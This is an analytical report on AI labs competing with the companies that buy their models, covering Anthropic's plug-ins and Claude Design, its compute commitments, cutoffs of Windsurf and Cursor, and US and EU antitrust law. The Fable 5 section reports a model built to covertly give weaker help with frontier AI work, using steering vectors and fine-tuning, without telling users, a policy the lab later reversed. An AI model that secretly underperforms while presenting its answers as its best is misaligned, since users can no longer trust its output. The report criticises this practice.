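Claude Code's main competitor was also one of Anthropic's largest customers. In 2026, Anthropic also launched products for lawyers and designers, which competed with established public companies as well as startups. Shares in some of the public companies fell sharply within days of a launch. It takes much longer to learn whether those companies lost customers.

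### The Cowork plug-ins

Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released in January 2026, is an agent for office work. The user gives it access to a folder and describes a task, and Cowork reads, edits and creates files until it has finished. It works much like Claude Code but doesn't require typing commands into a terminal.

At the end of that month, Anthropic added 11 open-source plug-ins, each tailoring Cowork to one kind of work, such as sales, finance, marketing or law. A plug-in consists mostly of written instructions, along with commands for common tasks and connections to other software. Anyone can read the instructions and change them to suit their company.

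According to *After Anthropic, AI's low-calorie growth is over* (Monasterio, 2026), the legal plug-in handles contract review, compliance and the triage of non-disclosure agreements. Companies sign many of these agreements, usually on similar terms, so a legal department can save time by separating the routine ones from those that need a lawyer's attention. For longer contracts, the plug-in compares each clause with the department's usual position and suggests new wording where the two differ. Anthropic told users to have a qualified lawyer check the results.

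The plug-in was a set of instructions, with no new model and no database of court decisions. A legal department could have written something similar itself with some effort. In that sense it was a wrapper, much like the ones startups were selling. But a startup must charge enough for its wrapper to cover the cost of tokens and make a profit, while Anthropic gave its instructions away and earned money from the Claude subscription.

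### The fall in share prices

Monasterio cites a Bloomberg estimate that companies in software, financial services and asset management lost about $285 billion in market value. Shares of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by as much as 18%. Shares of LegalZoom, which helps small businesses and individuals with legal paperwork, fell by nearly 20%.

These falls happened too quickly to reflect lost sales. Thomson Reuters sells mostly by subscription, and few customers could have tested the plug-in and cancelled soon enough to affect the company's accounts within a week. Investors were revising their estimates of profits years in the future, which make up most of a share's value.

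A simple formula shows how sensitive a share price is to such guesses. Let P be the profit a company will pay its shareholders next year, r the yearly return they require, and g the rate at which they expect the profit to grow indefinitely. The company is then worth

**V = P / (r − g)**

Suppose P is $100 million, r is 9% and g is 4%. The company is then worth $2 billion. If investors lower their growth forecast to 3%, its value falls 17%, to $1.67 billion, even though they expect the same profit next year. A drop like the one at Thomson Reuters can therefore come from a small change in forecasts.

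Investors may still have been right. Renewals are a better test than share prices, but they can also be misleading, because a company can keep its customers by charging them less. Its customer count would then hold steady while the threat from Anthropic reduced its profit.

The range of companies affected suggests that investors were reacting to more than the plug-in's features. The plug-in was designed for companies' own legal departments, but LegalZoom mostly serves people who don't have one, and asset managers don't sell contract review. Investors probably took the release as a sign of how many markets Anthropic could enter, and how cheaply.

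Anthropic's later launches gave that view some support. In May it added Claude for Legal, Claude for Small Business and agents for financial services, according to PYMNTS. Claude for Small Business is aimed at the kind of customer LegalZoom serves. But LegalZoom also files documents with government offices and connects customers with lawyers, so a business owner who drafts a document with Claude may still need to pay someone for those services.

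### Harvey and a model trained for law

Harvey sells software for legal research, drafting and document review to law firms and corporate legal departments. It started in 2022 using models from OpenAI, an early investor. Harvey soon found that GPT-4 was weak at open-ended research into court decisions, even when Harvey's software retrieved relevant documents for it.

The two companies therefore trained a custom version of GPT-4 on case law, using the equivalent of about 10 billion tokens of legal text. In 97% of comparisons, lawyers from large firms preferred its answers to those of the ordinary GPT-4. Competitors who bought GPT-4 through the API couldn't offer the same quality.

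In May 2025 Harvey reported that seven general models could beat the system it had originally scored on BigLaw Bench, its own test of legal work. It then began offering models from Anthropic and Google as well. Training a custom model had given Harvey a temporary advantage over other legal startups, but it had also tied Harvey more closely to OpenAI, because the custom model was a version of OpenAI's own. Composer did not tie Cursor to a lab in the same way, because it started from a model that Cursor had downloaded.

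Harvey and its competitors now have to offer something besides better answers. PYMNTS, summarising a report by The Information, lists three replies that application companies give when customers ask why they shouldn't buy from Anthropic instead. The companies say their products fit the way an industry works, meet its requirements for observability (records of what the software did at each step), and offer models from several labs. Anthropic can copy the first two with enough effort, but it has much less reason to copy the third, because a legal product that sent its hardest questions to OpenAI would promote a competitor's models.

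### Claude Design and the quarrel with Figma

Figma makes browser-based software that teams use to design apps and websites together. It was a close partner of Anthropic and used Claude in an assistant for designers, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma’s board* (2026). Krieger, who co-founded Instagram before becoming Anthropic's chief product officer, resigned less than a year after joining the board.

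Krieger resigned from the board on April 14, 2026. The same day, The Information reported that Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.7, would come with design tools. Anthropic announced Claude Design three days later. A user describes an app screen, a prototype or a set of slides, and Claude produces a first version that the user can revise by asking for changes. Figma's customers make many of the same things, and Figma already had a product, Make, that builds working prototypes from a description.

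By then Krieger had become co-lead of Anthropic's Labs team, which developed Claude Design, according to *A Board Departure And Product Launch Sparked An Anthropic And Figma Feud* (Konrad, 2026). Three days after the launch, at a private AI event, a Figma director asked the company's chief executive, Dylan Field, about Anthropic. Field praised Krieger's work on the board but said of Anthropic, "They were not consistently candid in their communications." OpenAI's board had used almost the same words when it dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and most people at the event would have recognized the reference. Konrad's sources indicated that Anthropic had not expected a quarrel.

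*Mike Krieger Exits Figma Board as Anthropic Targets the Canvas* (Anochie, 2026) reports that Figma had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that Krieger's departure was not due to any disagreement. This doesn't contradict Field. Public companies have to disclose when a director leaves over a dispute about how the company is run, but Krieger could have had no such dispute and still needed to leave because his employer was about to compete with Figma.

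In *Figma's Apple Moment; Allbirds' AI Pivot*, Peers compares Krieger's resignation with that of Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, who left Apple's board in the summer of 2009. Google was by then developing Android phones and had just announced an operating system for computers. In both cases, a director had access to a company's plans while his own employer prepared a competing product. A director who resigns still knows what he learned on the board. In his reported remarks, Field complained about how Anthropic had communicated and did not suggest that Krieger misused anything he learned at Figma.

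Other customers had also noticed a change. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic used to tell them when it was going to introduce a product that might compete with theirs, but no longer always does. A warning gives an application company time to change its plans or its supplier, so a lab that expects to compete with that company has a reason not to give one. Figma might reasonably have expected more warning than most customers, since an Anthropic executive sat on its board.

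### Figma after the launch

In June Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, asked Field whether he felt betrayed, and Field answered, "It's complicated" (*An Interview with Figma CEO Dylan Field About Design and AI*). Figma's market value was then below $10 billion, down from the $56.3 billion it reached after listing its shares in 2025. Adobe had agreed in 2022 to buy the company for about $20 billion, but resistance from regulators ended the deal.

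Claude Design can explain only part of this fall. Figma's shares had already lost more than half their peak value by the end of 2025, months before the launch. They rose 5% after Figma disclosed Krieger's resignation, according to Shopifreaks.

Figma's results looked much better than its share price. Thompson noted that in its latest quarter the company had beaten expectations by its largest margin ever. But that quarter ended in March, so the results can't reflect how customers responded to a product that Anthropic announced in April. Later sales may be harder to interpret because Figma is among the companies offering new discounts on AI products, according to The Information's *Software Firms Discount AI to Keep Customers From Anthropic, OpenAI*.

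Field thinks AI will increase demand for Figma. He argues that as software becomes cheaper to produce, companies will need good design to make theirs stand out, and that a model trained on existing work tends to produce conventional results. He also sees people moving between many tools, with some starting in a chatbot and finishing in Figma and others doing the reverse. At its June conference, Figma introduced a feature that puts working code on the same canvas as drawings, so that a designer can change either and apply the changes to the other.

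Figma also has a defence that Jasper lacked. When a whole team keeps its designs in Figma, one member who moves to Claude Design gives up the shared workspace. Kamepalli and colleagues theorise that this kind of attachment protects a dominant platform from a startup, but here it protects Figma from its supplier, Anthropic.

It protects Figma less when people work alone, as Field says many of Figma's users do. Thompson raised the related danger that one person with AI could do work that used to take a team, leaving Figma fewer teams to serve. Field called this "kind of a dark future". He said that people who build alone with AI become attached to a single idea and explore too few others. He may be right about the quality of their work, but a company that wants to save money might accept worse designs.

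Figma tries to keep the AI models it uses "swappable", in Field's word. It uses models from several labs, some open-weight models, and some very small ones that it has worked on itself. Thompson suggested that this policy gave Anthropic a reason to enter the market. Figma wants to learn from its customers' activity without passing that knowledge to its suppliers, and to be able to replace any of them. A lab that doesn't want to be replaceable needs its own relationship with designers. Ding made the same argument about Cursor.

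Field replied by comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, which had released products "in every area" before it pulled back from its video product, Sora, to concentrate on coding. He thought Anthropic was going through a similar phase and that some of its products might not last. If so, an application company could survive a lab's entry just by outlasting the lab's product. But it would need money to do that, and the lab's launch may make money harder to raise.

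### Salesforce and Canva

Other software companies have been more willing to let people reach their products through a lab's product. Salesforce seems unafraid of customers using Claude to work with its applications and databases without opening them, according to The Information's *Why Salesforce and Figma Are Placing Opposing Bets*, while Figma wants a different future. Their products may explain the difference. Salesforce stores companies' customer records, which Claude needs to answer questions about those customers. Much of what people pay Figma for is the canvas they work on. If they did that work in Claude and used Figma only for storage, Figma would have far less to charge for.

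Canva, whose design software is popular with people who aren't designers, chose to cooperate with Anthropic. Users of Claude Design can send a draft to Canva and edit it there with their colleagues. Canva gets work that might otherwise have gone elsewhere, and Anthropic can offer good editing tools without building all of them.

Claude Design and Canva still compete to produce the first draft, because Canva sells its own AI that turns descriptions into designs. In Farrell and Weiser's terms, Canva's editor is a complement that makes Claude Design more valuable, and Anthropic has reason not to compete with the editor as long as that remains true. Canva's position would weaken if Anthropic improved the editing in Claude Design enough that users stopped exporting their drafts.

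### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic may compete with application companies "from time to time" in "select categories", according to the prospectus of October 26, 2026, which Tech.eu quotes.

Shareholders can sue a company that leaves an important risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers tend to mention anything that might go wrong. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, describes such documents as mostly repetitive boilerplate. The sentence is therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic intends to do next. It is more useful as an admission, because the company can no longer tell customers that it doesn't plan to compete with any of them.

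The prospectus's phrase "from time to time" also understates how often Anthropic had already launched such products. The report that PYMNTS summarises lists 13 industry-specific tools, from Claude Code in February 2025 to the launches of May 2026, or about one every five weeks. The count doesn't show how many customers each tool threatened, and some may have threatened very few, but an application company reading the prospectus had reason to expect more launches than the wording suggests.

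### $900.9 billion of commitments

Some observers expect Anthropic to enter many more markets because of its computing commitments. Its amended prospectus of November 10 lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, up from $895.4 billion in an earlier filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Nearly all of this is for computing and supporting infrastructure. The table breaks down the total by due date, assuming that the filing's figure for the years to 2030 includes the first 12 months.

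| Period | Commitments ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | 380.9 | about 117 |
| 2031 to 2045 | about 449 | about 30 |

Electricity is probably one reason Anthropic's commitments extend so far into the future. Some of its power agreements last 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). By June 30, the company had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started.

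Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that pace. The first year's commitments alone would use up all of that. From late 2027, the commitments rise to an average of about $117 billion a year, excluding staff costs. Kahn reports that, as of June 2026, customers had signed contracts that would bring Anthropic about $10.8 billion in future revenue, little more than 1% of Anthropic's own commitments.

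Monasterio concludes that Anthropic has "no choice but to scale", and that this will push it further into the markets of companies that build on its models. He quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warning that a lab can go bankrupt if it buys computing power for growth that arrives even a year late. Monasterio runs Kalepa, which sells AI to insurers, and he argues that companies with special data or their customers' trust will survive the labs' expansion. That conclusion favors Kalepa, but this doesn't make his reasoning about Anthropic wrong.

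The total overstates the immediate pressure. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, almost twice the first year's commitments. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it considers possible, so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. He also described the opposite risk, that a lab buys too little computing and loses customers to competitors.

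Anthropic can also use its computing for research and future models. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for those purposes, and $2.4 billion on serving its customers. But customers ultimately have to pay for both, unless investors do.

A product for a single profession would contribute only a small part of $117 billion a year. Claude Code, by far the best known of Anthropic's specialised products, had annualised revenue of $2.5 billion in early 2026, and Anthropic would need about 47 businesses of that size to reach the total. It could try to build dozens of them, as Monasterio expects, or sell far more tokens to other companies.

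### Why Anthropic also needs its API customers

Anthropic gets about four-fifths of its revenue from usage fees, and it says in its prospectus that it "must grow our customer base" to meet its commitments. A new legal product might take years to earn much, whereas an application company that distrusts Anthropic can move its spending to another lab almost at once. The commitments therefore give Anthropic a reason to expand, but also to be careful not to lose the trust of application companies.

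Which reason is stronger depends partly on how much computing a new product uses. In the inequality M > C + T, M is the profit from the lab's own application, C is the API profit it loses in that market, and T is the API profit it loses elsewhere. When a lab has already paid for computing that would otherwise stand idle, using it costs almost nothing extra, which raises M. It also raises C and T, because the lab saves almost nothing when an API customer leaves and so loses nearly all of that customer's payment as profit.

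Suppose a lab's contract-review product would bring in $30 million a year and cost $8 million in computing and $10 million in staff and other expenses. It would drive away contract-review startups that paid the lab $10 million for tokens that cost $4 million to produce. In the first pair of cases below, wary customers in other markets also withdraw $5 million of spending, which would have cost the lab $2 million to serve. In the second pair, they withdraw $15 million, which would have cost $6 million to serve.

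| Invented case ($ million a year) | M | C | T | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few leave elsewhere, computing bought as needed | 12 | 6 | 3 | +3 |
| Few leave elsewhere, idle computing already paid for | 20 | 10 | 5 | +5 |
| Many leave elsewhere, computing bought as needed | 12 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| Many leave elsewhere, idle computing already paid for | 20 | 10 | 15 | −5 |

When a lab has idle computing, a good decision to enter a market becomes better and a bad one worse, because entry changes how much of the lab's computing is used. If few customers leave, the new product uses $8 million of computing and displaces $6 million, so fewer machines stand idle. If many leave, entry displaces $10 million and more machines stand idle.

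On this reasoning, large commitments should push Anthropic towards products that use a lot of computing its customers would not otherwise have bought. Coding agents fit well because they can work for hours on one request. A tool that sorts confidentiality agreements uses far less, and if it replaces a startup that was already buying the same tokens, it adds no demand for computing.

Anthropic can also reduce the risk by making it harder for customers to leave. Its discounted multi-year contracts make revenue more predictable and lower C and T while they last. An application company that accepts the discount gives up the option of taking its spending elsewhere, which may be its best protection if Anthropic enters its market.

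## Access withdrawn or limited: Windsurf, Cursor and Fable 5

With its multi-year discounts, Anthropic asks customers to rely on its models for a long time. But it can withdraw access quickly, as it did with the coding company Windsurf in June 2025.

### Windsurf

Windsurf sold an AI code editor much like Cursor and offered Claude among its models. In the spring of 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 that May, Windsurf did not get direct access. The American Bazaar reported that Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Devin, a coding agent from the startup Cognition, seemed to have direct access from the first day. In early June, Anthropic also withdrew most of the capacity that Windsurf bought for two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had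 less than five days' notice and had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

*Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview* reports that Windsurf soon found other providers to run the older models. It still lacked Claude 4, which its users could use only by opening their own Anthropic accounts and entering an API key in the editor. They then paid Anthropic for every token, on top of any Windsurf subscription.

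Anthropic first said it was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Its co-founder Jared Kaplan was more direct a few days later, saying it would be "odd" for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power.

The shortage may have been real, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf. Cursor and Copilot also competed with Claude Code and kept their access. The expected sale to OpenAI explains the difference better. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) pointed out that, as far as outsiders knew, Windsurf was still independent.

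The sale to OpenAI never happened. Journalists attributed this to a dispute over whether Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, would get rights to Windsurf's technology. On July 11 Google hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and some of their researchers, and paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a non-exclusive licence to the technology. Google took no shares in Windsurf. Three days later Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company, including the editor and the brand, and to take on the remaining staff.

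Cognition announced that Windsurf's editor again had full access to the latest Claude models, though this came too late to help Windsurf as an independent company. The editor still competed with Claude Code but was no longer likely to belong to OpenAI, so the restored access supports Kaplan's explanation.

### OpenAI's plan to leave Cursor

Cursor was in a similar position a year later, when SpaceX, which has its own AI lab, bought Cursor's maker. The contract under which OpenAI supplied models to Cursor gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to cancel. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) proposed November 12 as the shutoff date and described the 76 days' notice as the longest the contract allowed. Cursor would get no future models in the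 meantime, including Astra.

OpenAI said it didn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter, now part of SpaceX, of breaking a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought Twitter. It also said Musk had admitted under oath that his AI lab, xAI, had violated OpenAI's terms. Musk had sued OpenAI and lost earlier that year. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Musk responded to the announcement with "I couldn't care less," and that Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell said he was talking to OpenAI about a solution.

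OpenAI extended its November 12 deadline for cutting off Cursor and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*. OpenAI's models stay in the editor, which SpaceX renamed Grok Build that week. Reuters' *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models* (2026) confirms that the agreement covers the GPT-6 family and widens access to Astra.

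IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) had interpreted the August notice as a way to strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. OpenAI would have gained if programmers had left Cursor for Codex. But the final agreement adds protections for how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their outputs, which suggests that OpenAI was at least partly worried about distillation, since a company that trains its own models could use those outputs as training data. OpenAI may also have sent the notice to get better terms. Its models handled little of Cursor's traffic, so neither side would have lost much business from a cutoff.

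### Fable 5's hidden limits

Anthropic's restrictions on Fable 5 affected many more customers, although most of them would never have noticed. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026, with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. In one paragraph, the company disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help with developing frontier models and that users would not be told. The restricted work included designing AI chips and building the systems that train a large model across many machines.

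Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original text, which lists three methods. Anthropic could alter the user's prompt before it reached the model, use steering vectors to push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, and fine-tune a small part of the model to perform worse on these tasks. For risky requests about hacking or biology, by contrast, Fable 5 openly switched the user to a weaker model.

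Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic, but the share would have been much higher for companies that train models. Because the limits were secret, even developers who never triggered them couldn't tell whether a poor answer meant that the model had failed or that Anthropic had weakened it.

Researchers protested the covert limits within hours. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), the policy analyst Dean Ball called them "secret sabotage" and said they strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else.

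The next day Anthropic apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff," and promised to make the limits visible. According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), a restricted request in its apps now goes to an Opus model and the user sees a notice. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request and returns a reason, and the customer's software can then try another model. The restriction remains, and Willison (2026) argued that Anthropic should have dropped it.

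Anthropic says it wants to avoid speeding up other developers whose models may be as dangerous as its own but less well protected. The system card also notes that Anthropic's terms already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and one of the card's headings calls the original limits "competitive use safeguards". *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary, describes both the safety motive and the competitive one as legitimate and says Anthropic probably had a mixture of the two.

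This restriction is unlikely to do much harm to a startup that only sends contracts to Fable 5 for review. It is more likely to affect Cursor, which made Composer by continuing the pretraining of an open-weight model. The limits therefore mainly affect customers trying to become less dependent on the labs.

### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

Fable 5 also came with a new data retention rule. Many business customers had zero data retention contracts, under which Anthropic did not store their prompts or the model's answers. From June 9, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from its most capable models for at least 30 days, even when customers used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the rule overrode existing agreements and customers could not opt out.

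Some customers feared that Anthropic would train new models on their data and use those models to build more competing products, according to 卜's *不作死就不会死”，硅谷开始反Anthropic，Claude产品被强令封杀*, a Chinese account of a *Wall Street Journal* report. Only two months earlier, Anthropic had launched Claude Design, which competes with its partner Figma. Sarah Sachs, who leads AI work at the software company Notion, said of that launch that some companies had perhaps been too trusting.

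Anthropic denied that it would use the data this way. A spokesperson told the *Journal* that employees could not read the stored conversations and that the company had promised not to train on them. In September Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* repeated that the company had never trained on business customers' data without permission "and never will". It explained that attackers can spread their work over many sessions and accounts, so software that checks each conversation and then deletes it will miss the pattern.

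The explanation is plausible, and none of these sources presents evidence that Anthropic copied a product from stored prompts. Anthropic wouldn't need the prompts to choose its next market, because it knows how much each customer spends and can see on public websites what customers sell. The promise not to train on prompts doesn't stop it from using either kind of information for that purpose.

The September announcement also said customers will be able to get around the rule by storing the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software will check the data for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee will need to look at it. Until this system is ready, eligible customers get zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it designed the system with more than 100 customers. Anthropic also had a commercial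 reason to relax the rule, because OpenAI and other competitors had kept zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch*.

### Whether labs will reserve their best models

Some investors expect labs to go much further. They have warned developers that Anthropic may keep its most advanced technology for its own applications, according to 龙's account of The Information's August 2026 report. The table separates this prediction from what the labs have done.

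| Act or claim | What has happened | Reason the lab gave | How the lab could gain commercially |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic cuts Windsurf's supply of Claude | Done in June 2025; access later returned | OpenAI's expected purchase and scarce computing | Keeps Claude from a competing lab |
| OpenAI withdraws from Cursor | Announced, postponed and cancelled | Distrust of Musk's companies | Programmers may move to Codex |
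| Fable 5 limits help with frontier AI development | Done in June 2026; made visible within days | Other developers may lack safeguards | Slows competing labs |
| Anthropic sells Mythos 5 only to approved partners | Done in June 2026 | Hacking and biological weapons | Little, since it gives up sales |
| Labs reserve their best models for their own products | Predicted | None | Their applications outperform those of API customers |

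Mythos 5 is the closest thing to a reserved model. It is Fable 5 without some of the safeguards, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* still restricts it to approved partners. But the system card reports that the two score about the same wherever the safeguards don't intervene, so an application company in most fields loses little by using Fable 5.

The difference matters more in cybersecurity and biology. Anthropic has begun to work on drug discovery, according to 龙. A biology startup that uses Fable 5 may have its hardest questions sent to a weaker model, while Anthropic can use the stronger one itself, though it has also promised access for vetted researchers. A security rule can give Anthropic this advantage even if the lab doesn't intend to harm competitors.

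A former Anthropic researcher told The Information that preventing distillation completely is basically impossible. A lab worried enough about being copied this way might stop selling its best model through the API, which is also what it would do to favour its own applications.

Checking whether a lab offers the model to the public in another form can help distinguish the motives. If hackers can use the model in the lab's chatbot, keeping it out of the API does much less for security. Preventing distillation would be a somewhat better excuse, since it is easier to collect millions of answers through an API than through a chat window. A lab that released its best model only inside a legal assistant or a coding tool would struggle to explain the choice without mentioning competition.

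Reserving a model would also be expensive. Anthropic depends on usage fees, and customers who lost the best Claude model could buy from OpenAI or Google instead. The prediction becomes more plausible if one lab gets far ahead, because its customers would then have no equally good alternative.

### What it costs to leave

Competing labs have already limited the damage in these cases. Hours after OpenAI announced that it would leave Cursor, Anthropic said it would increase computing capacity for Claude there. Anthropic had good reason to want OpenAI's share of the traffic, even though Cursor competed with Claude Code.

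Letting users bring their own API keys is a weaker protection. It would have kept OpenAI's existing models working in Cursor, but each user would have paid OpenAI's standard prices. The editor company also loses control over what its customers pay, and the lab gains a direct relationship with those customers.

Open-weight models protect a company from every lab, because nobody can switch off a copy it has already downloaded. They used to be much worse than the best closed models. On December 3, 2026, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. The gap varies by task. In October, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

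If the three-month gap holds, a company that loses access to every lab can still offer roughly what the best models could do in early September. That is enough for many products, but it is much riskier in a market like coding, where customers constantly compare tools and a competitor with the newest model can win them over within weeks.

A startup that switches models has to pay for the changeover and may lose customers if the new model is worse. Suppose a contract-review startup earns $1 million a month and pays a lab $300,000 of that for tokens. An open-weight model would do the same work for $60,000 a month, but rewriting prompts and having lawyers check the results would cost $300,000 once. If weaker answers drive away 10% of customers, monthly profit before other costs still rises from $700,000 to $846,000, and the switch pays for itself in about two months. If 30% leave, monthly profit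 falls to $658,000. Monthly profit stays the same if about a quarter of customers leave.

These invented figures show why a company might stay with a lab it distrusts and still prepare to leave. If the lab cuts the startup off, the $700,000 is no longer an option, and switching to a weaker model is far better than having none, even if the startup loses 30% of its customers. Windsurf had only days' notice, and testing an alternative in advance shortens the time a startup spends without a working product.

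Open-weight models may not stay this close to the labs' models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants governments to act against "industrial-scale" distillation, according to 卜, though he says he has never called for a ban on open models. If some open-weight developers rely on distillation to keep up, stopping it would widen the gap and give the labs more power over their customers.

### Refusing to supply a rival under US law

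American companies are generally free to choose their customers, even when a refusal hurts a competitor. The main exception comes from a dispute between ski resorts. Aspen Skiing owned three of the four mountains in Aspen, Colorado, and for years it sold a joint ticket with Aspen Highlands, which owned the fourth. In 1978 it ended the arrangement after Highlands rejected a smaller share of the revenue. It then refused to sell its lift tickets to Highlands, even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% over four years. In 1985 the Supreme Court upheld a verdict against Aspen Skiing, which had given up sales and annoyed its own customers without a convincing business reason.

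The court narrowed this exception in 2004 in *Verizon v. Trinko*. A telecommunications law required Verizon to let competitors use its local telephone network. A customer of one competitor accused Verizon of deliberately serving those competitors badly. The justices rejected the antitrust claim because they worried that forced sharing would discourage investment and turn judges into price regulators. They placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of what the law forbids, and noted that Verizon had never chosen to sell these services to its competitors.

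A lab that cuts off an API customer resembles Aspen Skiing more than Verizon in that it sold the service voluntarily and still sells it to others. Mohan said Windsurf wanted to pay for full capacity, much as Highlands offered to buy tickets at retail price. But Anthropic could cite its computing shortage, and OpenAI could cite Musk's record with contracts. Either might count as a legitimate business reason.

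A startup would also have to prove that the lab had monopoly power, or a dangerous chance of getting it. Courts seldom find monopoly power in a company with less than half the market. By Ramp's figures, Anthropic and OpenAI each had about 40% of the US business market in May 2026. Defining the market more narrowly might help the startup, since Claude Code took about half of the spending on coding tools, but the lab would reply that programmers can choose from several good models.

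Legal challenges to quiet restrictions, such as slower answers for competitors, face the same obstacles, because *Trinko* also concerned poor service. The law is stricter about contracts that stop customers from buying elsewhere. A dominant lab that gave discounts only to companies that avoided other labs' models would run a greater legal risk than one that simply refused to sell.

### Refusal under EU law

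Under European law, too, the first question is whether a company is dominant. The traditional rule on refusals comes from *Bronner*, a 1998 case in which a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger competitor's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal is unlawful only if the service is indispensable, the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm requesting the service, and there is no objective justification. The newspaper could still sell through shops or the post, so it did not meet this test. A startup that can buy access to another lab's model would have the same problem.

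In February 2025, the court set an easier test for access to some platforms. Google had refused to let an Enel group company's app for finding and booking car-charging points work with Android Auto, its system for using phone apps on a car's screen. The judges ruled that a dominant company that built a platform for others to use can break the law by refusing access, even if the app could survive without it. Google could justify a refusal if access would threaten the platform's security or was technically impossible. Otherwise, it had to make the app work within a reasonable time and could charge a fair price.

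AI labs built their APIs for other firms to use, so this looser test could help a startup if a lab became dominant. A refusal on security grounds might still be lawful, so the lab's real motive would matter more. The European Commission generally considers dominance unlikely below a 40% market share, and American figures such as Ramp's can't establish whether a lab is dominant in Europe.

### Separation and equal access

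Competition law mostly acts after the damage is done, and a lawsuit can outlast the startup that brings it. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman propose rules that would apply in advance, drawing on the law of railways, telephone networks and other businesses that many firms depend on. They propose structural separation, which stops a company at one level of the AI supply chain from also operating at another, and equal access, which requires a supplier to serve all customers on the same terms.

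In 1906, Congress applied separation to the railways by barring them from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so a mining company no longer had to fear that the railway would favour its own coal. Applied strictly to AI, the same principle would let Anthropic sell tokens to Cursor and Harvey but not offer Claude Code or Claude for Legal. A lab without applications could not increase its own application sales by treating a customer badly, so regulators would not need to examine every slow response.

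A model is much harder to separate from an application than a railway is from a coal mine. Anthropic's legal plug-in was mostly a set of written instructions, and a better general model can replace a product without a separate launch. ChatGPT is an application too, so strict separation would take away OpenAI's main product and the revenue that helps pay for new models. Users could also lose the lower prices that are possible when there is one mark-up instead of two.

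Equal access would keep these products on the market. It would require a lab to offer its API customers the same models, speed and features as its own applications, at the same time. This would stop the lab from reserving its best model for itself, but not from launching a rival product.

Price is the hardest part of equal access. A flat Claude subscription can give heavy users far more tokens than the same money buys through the API. A competitor paying API prices may therefore be unable to match the subscription, even if it gets every model on the day of release. Equal access that included price would require Anthropic to charge those subscribers more or sell tokens to competitors for less. A regulator could cap API prices, but if Farrell and Weiser's argument about Baxter's Law applies here, a cap would give a lab more reason to seek its profit in applications and to serve competitors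 poorly.

Equal access also needs exceptions for security and for customers who break their contracts, and a lab could abuse those exceptions. OpenAI's case against SpaceX rested partly on what other Musk companies had done, so a regulator would have had to decide whether that justified refusing Cursor. Restrictions like the revised ones on Fable 5 would be easier to check, because the API returns a reason each time it blocks a request. An auditor could send the same requests from a competitor's account and from the lab's own application and compare the results. The original limits would have been much harder to police, since a deliberately weakened answer can look like an ordinary mistake.

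## Investors that own both a lab and its competitors

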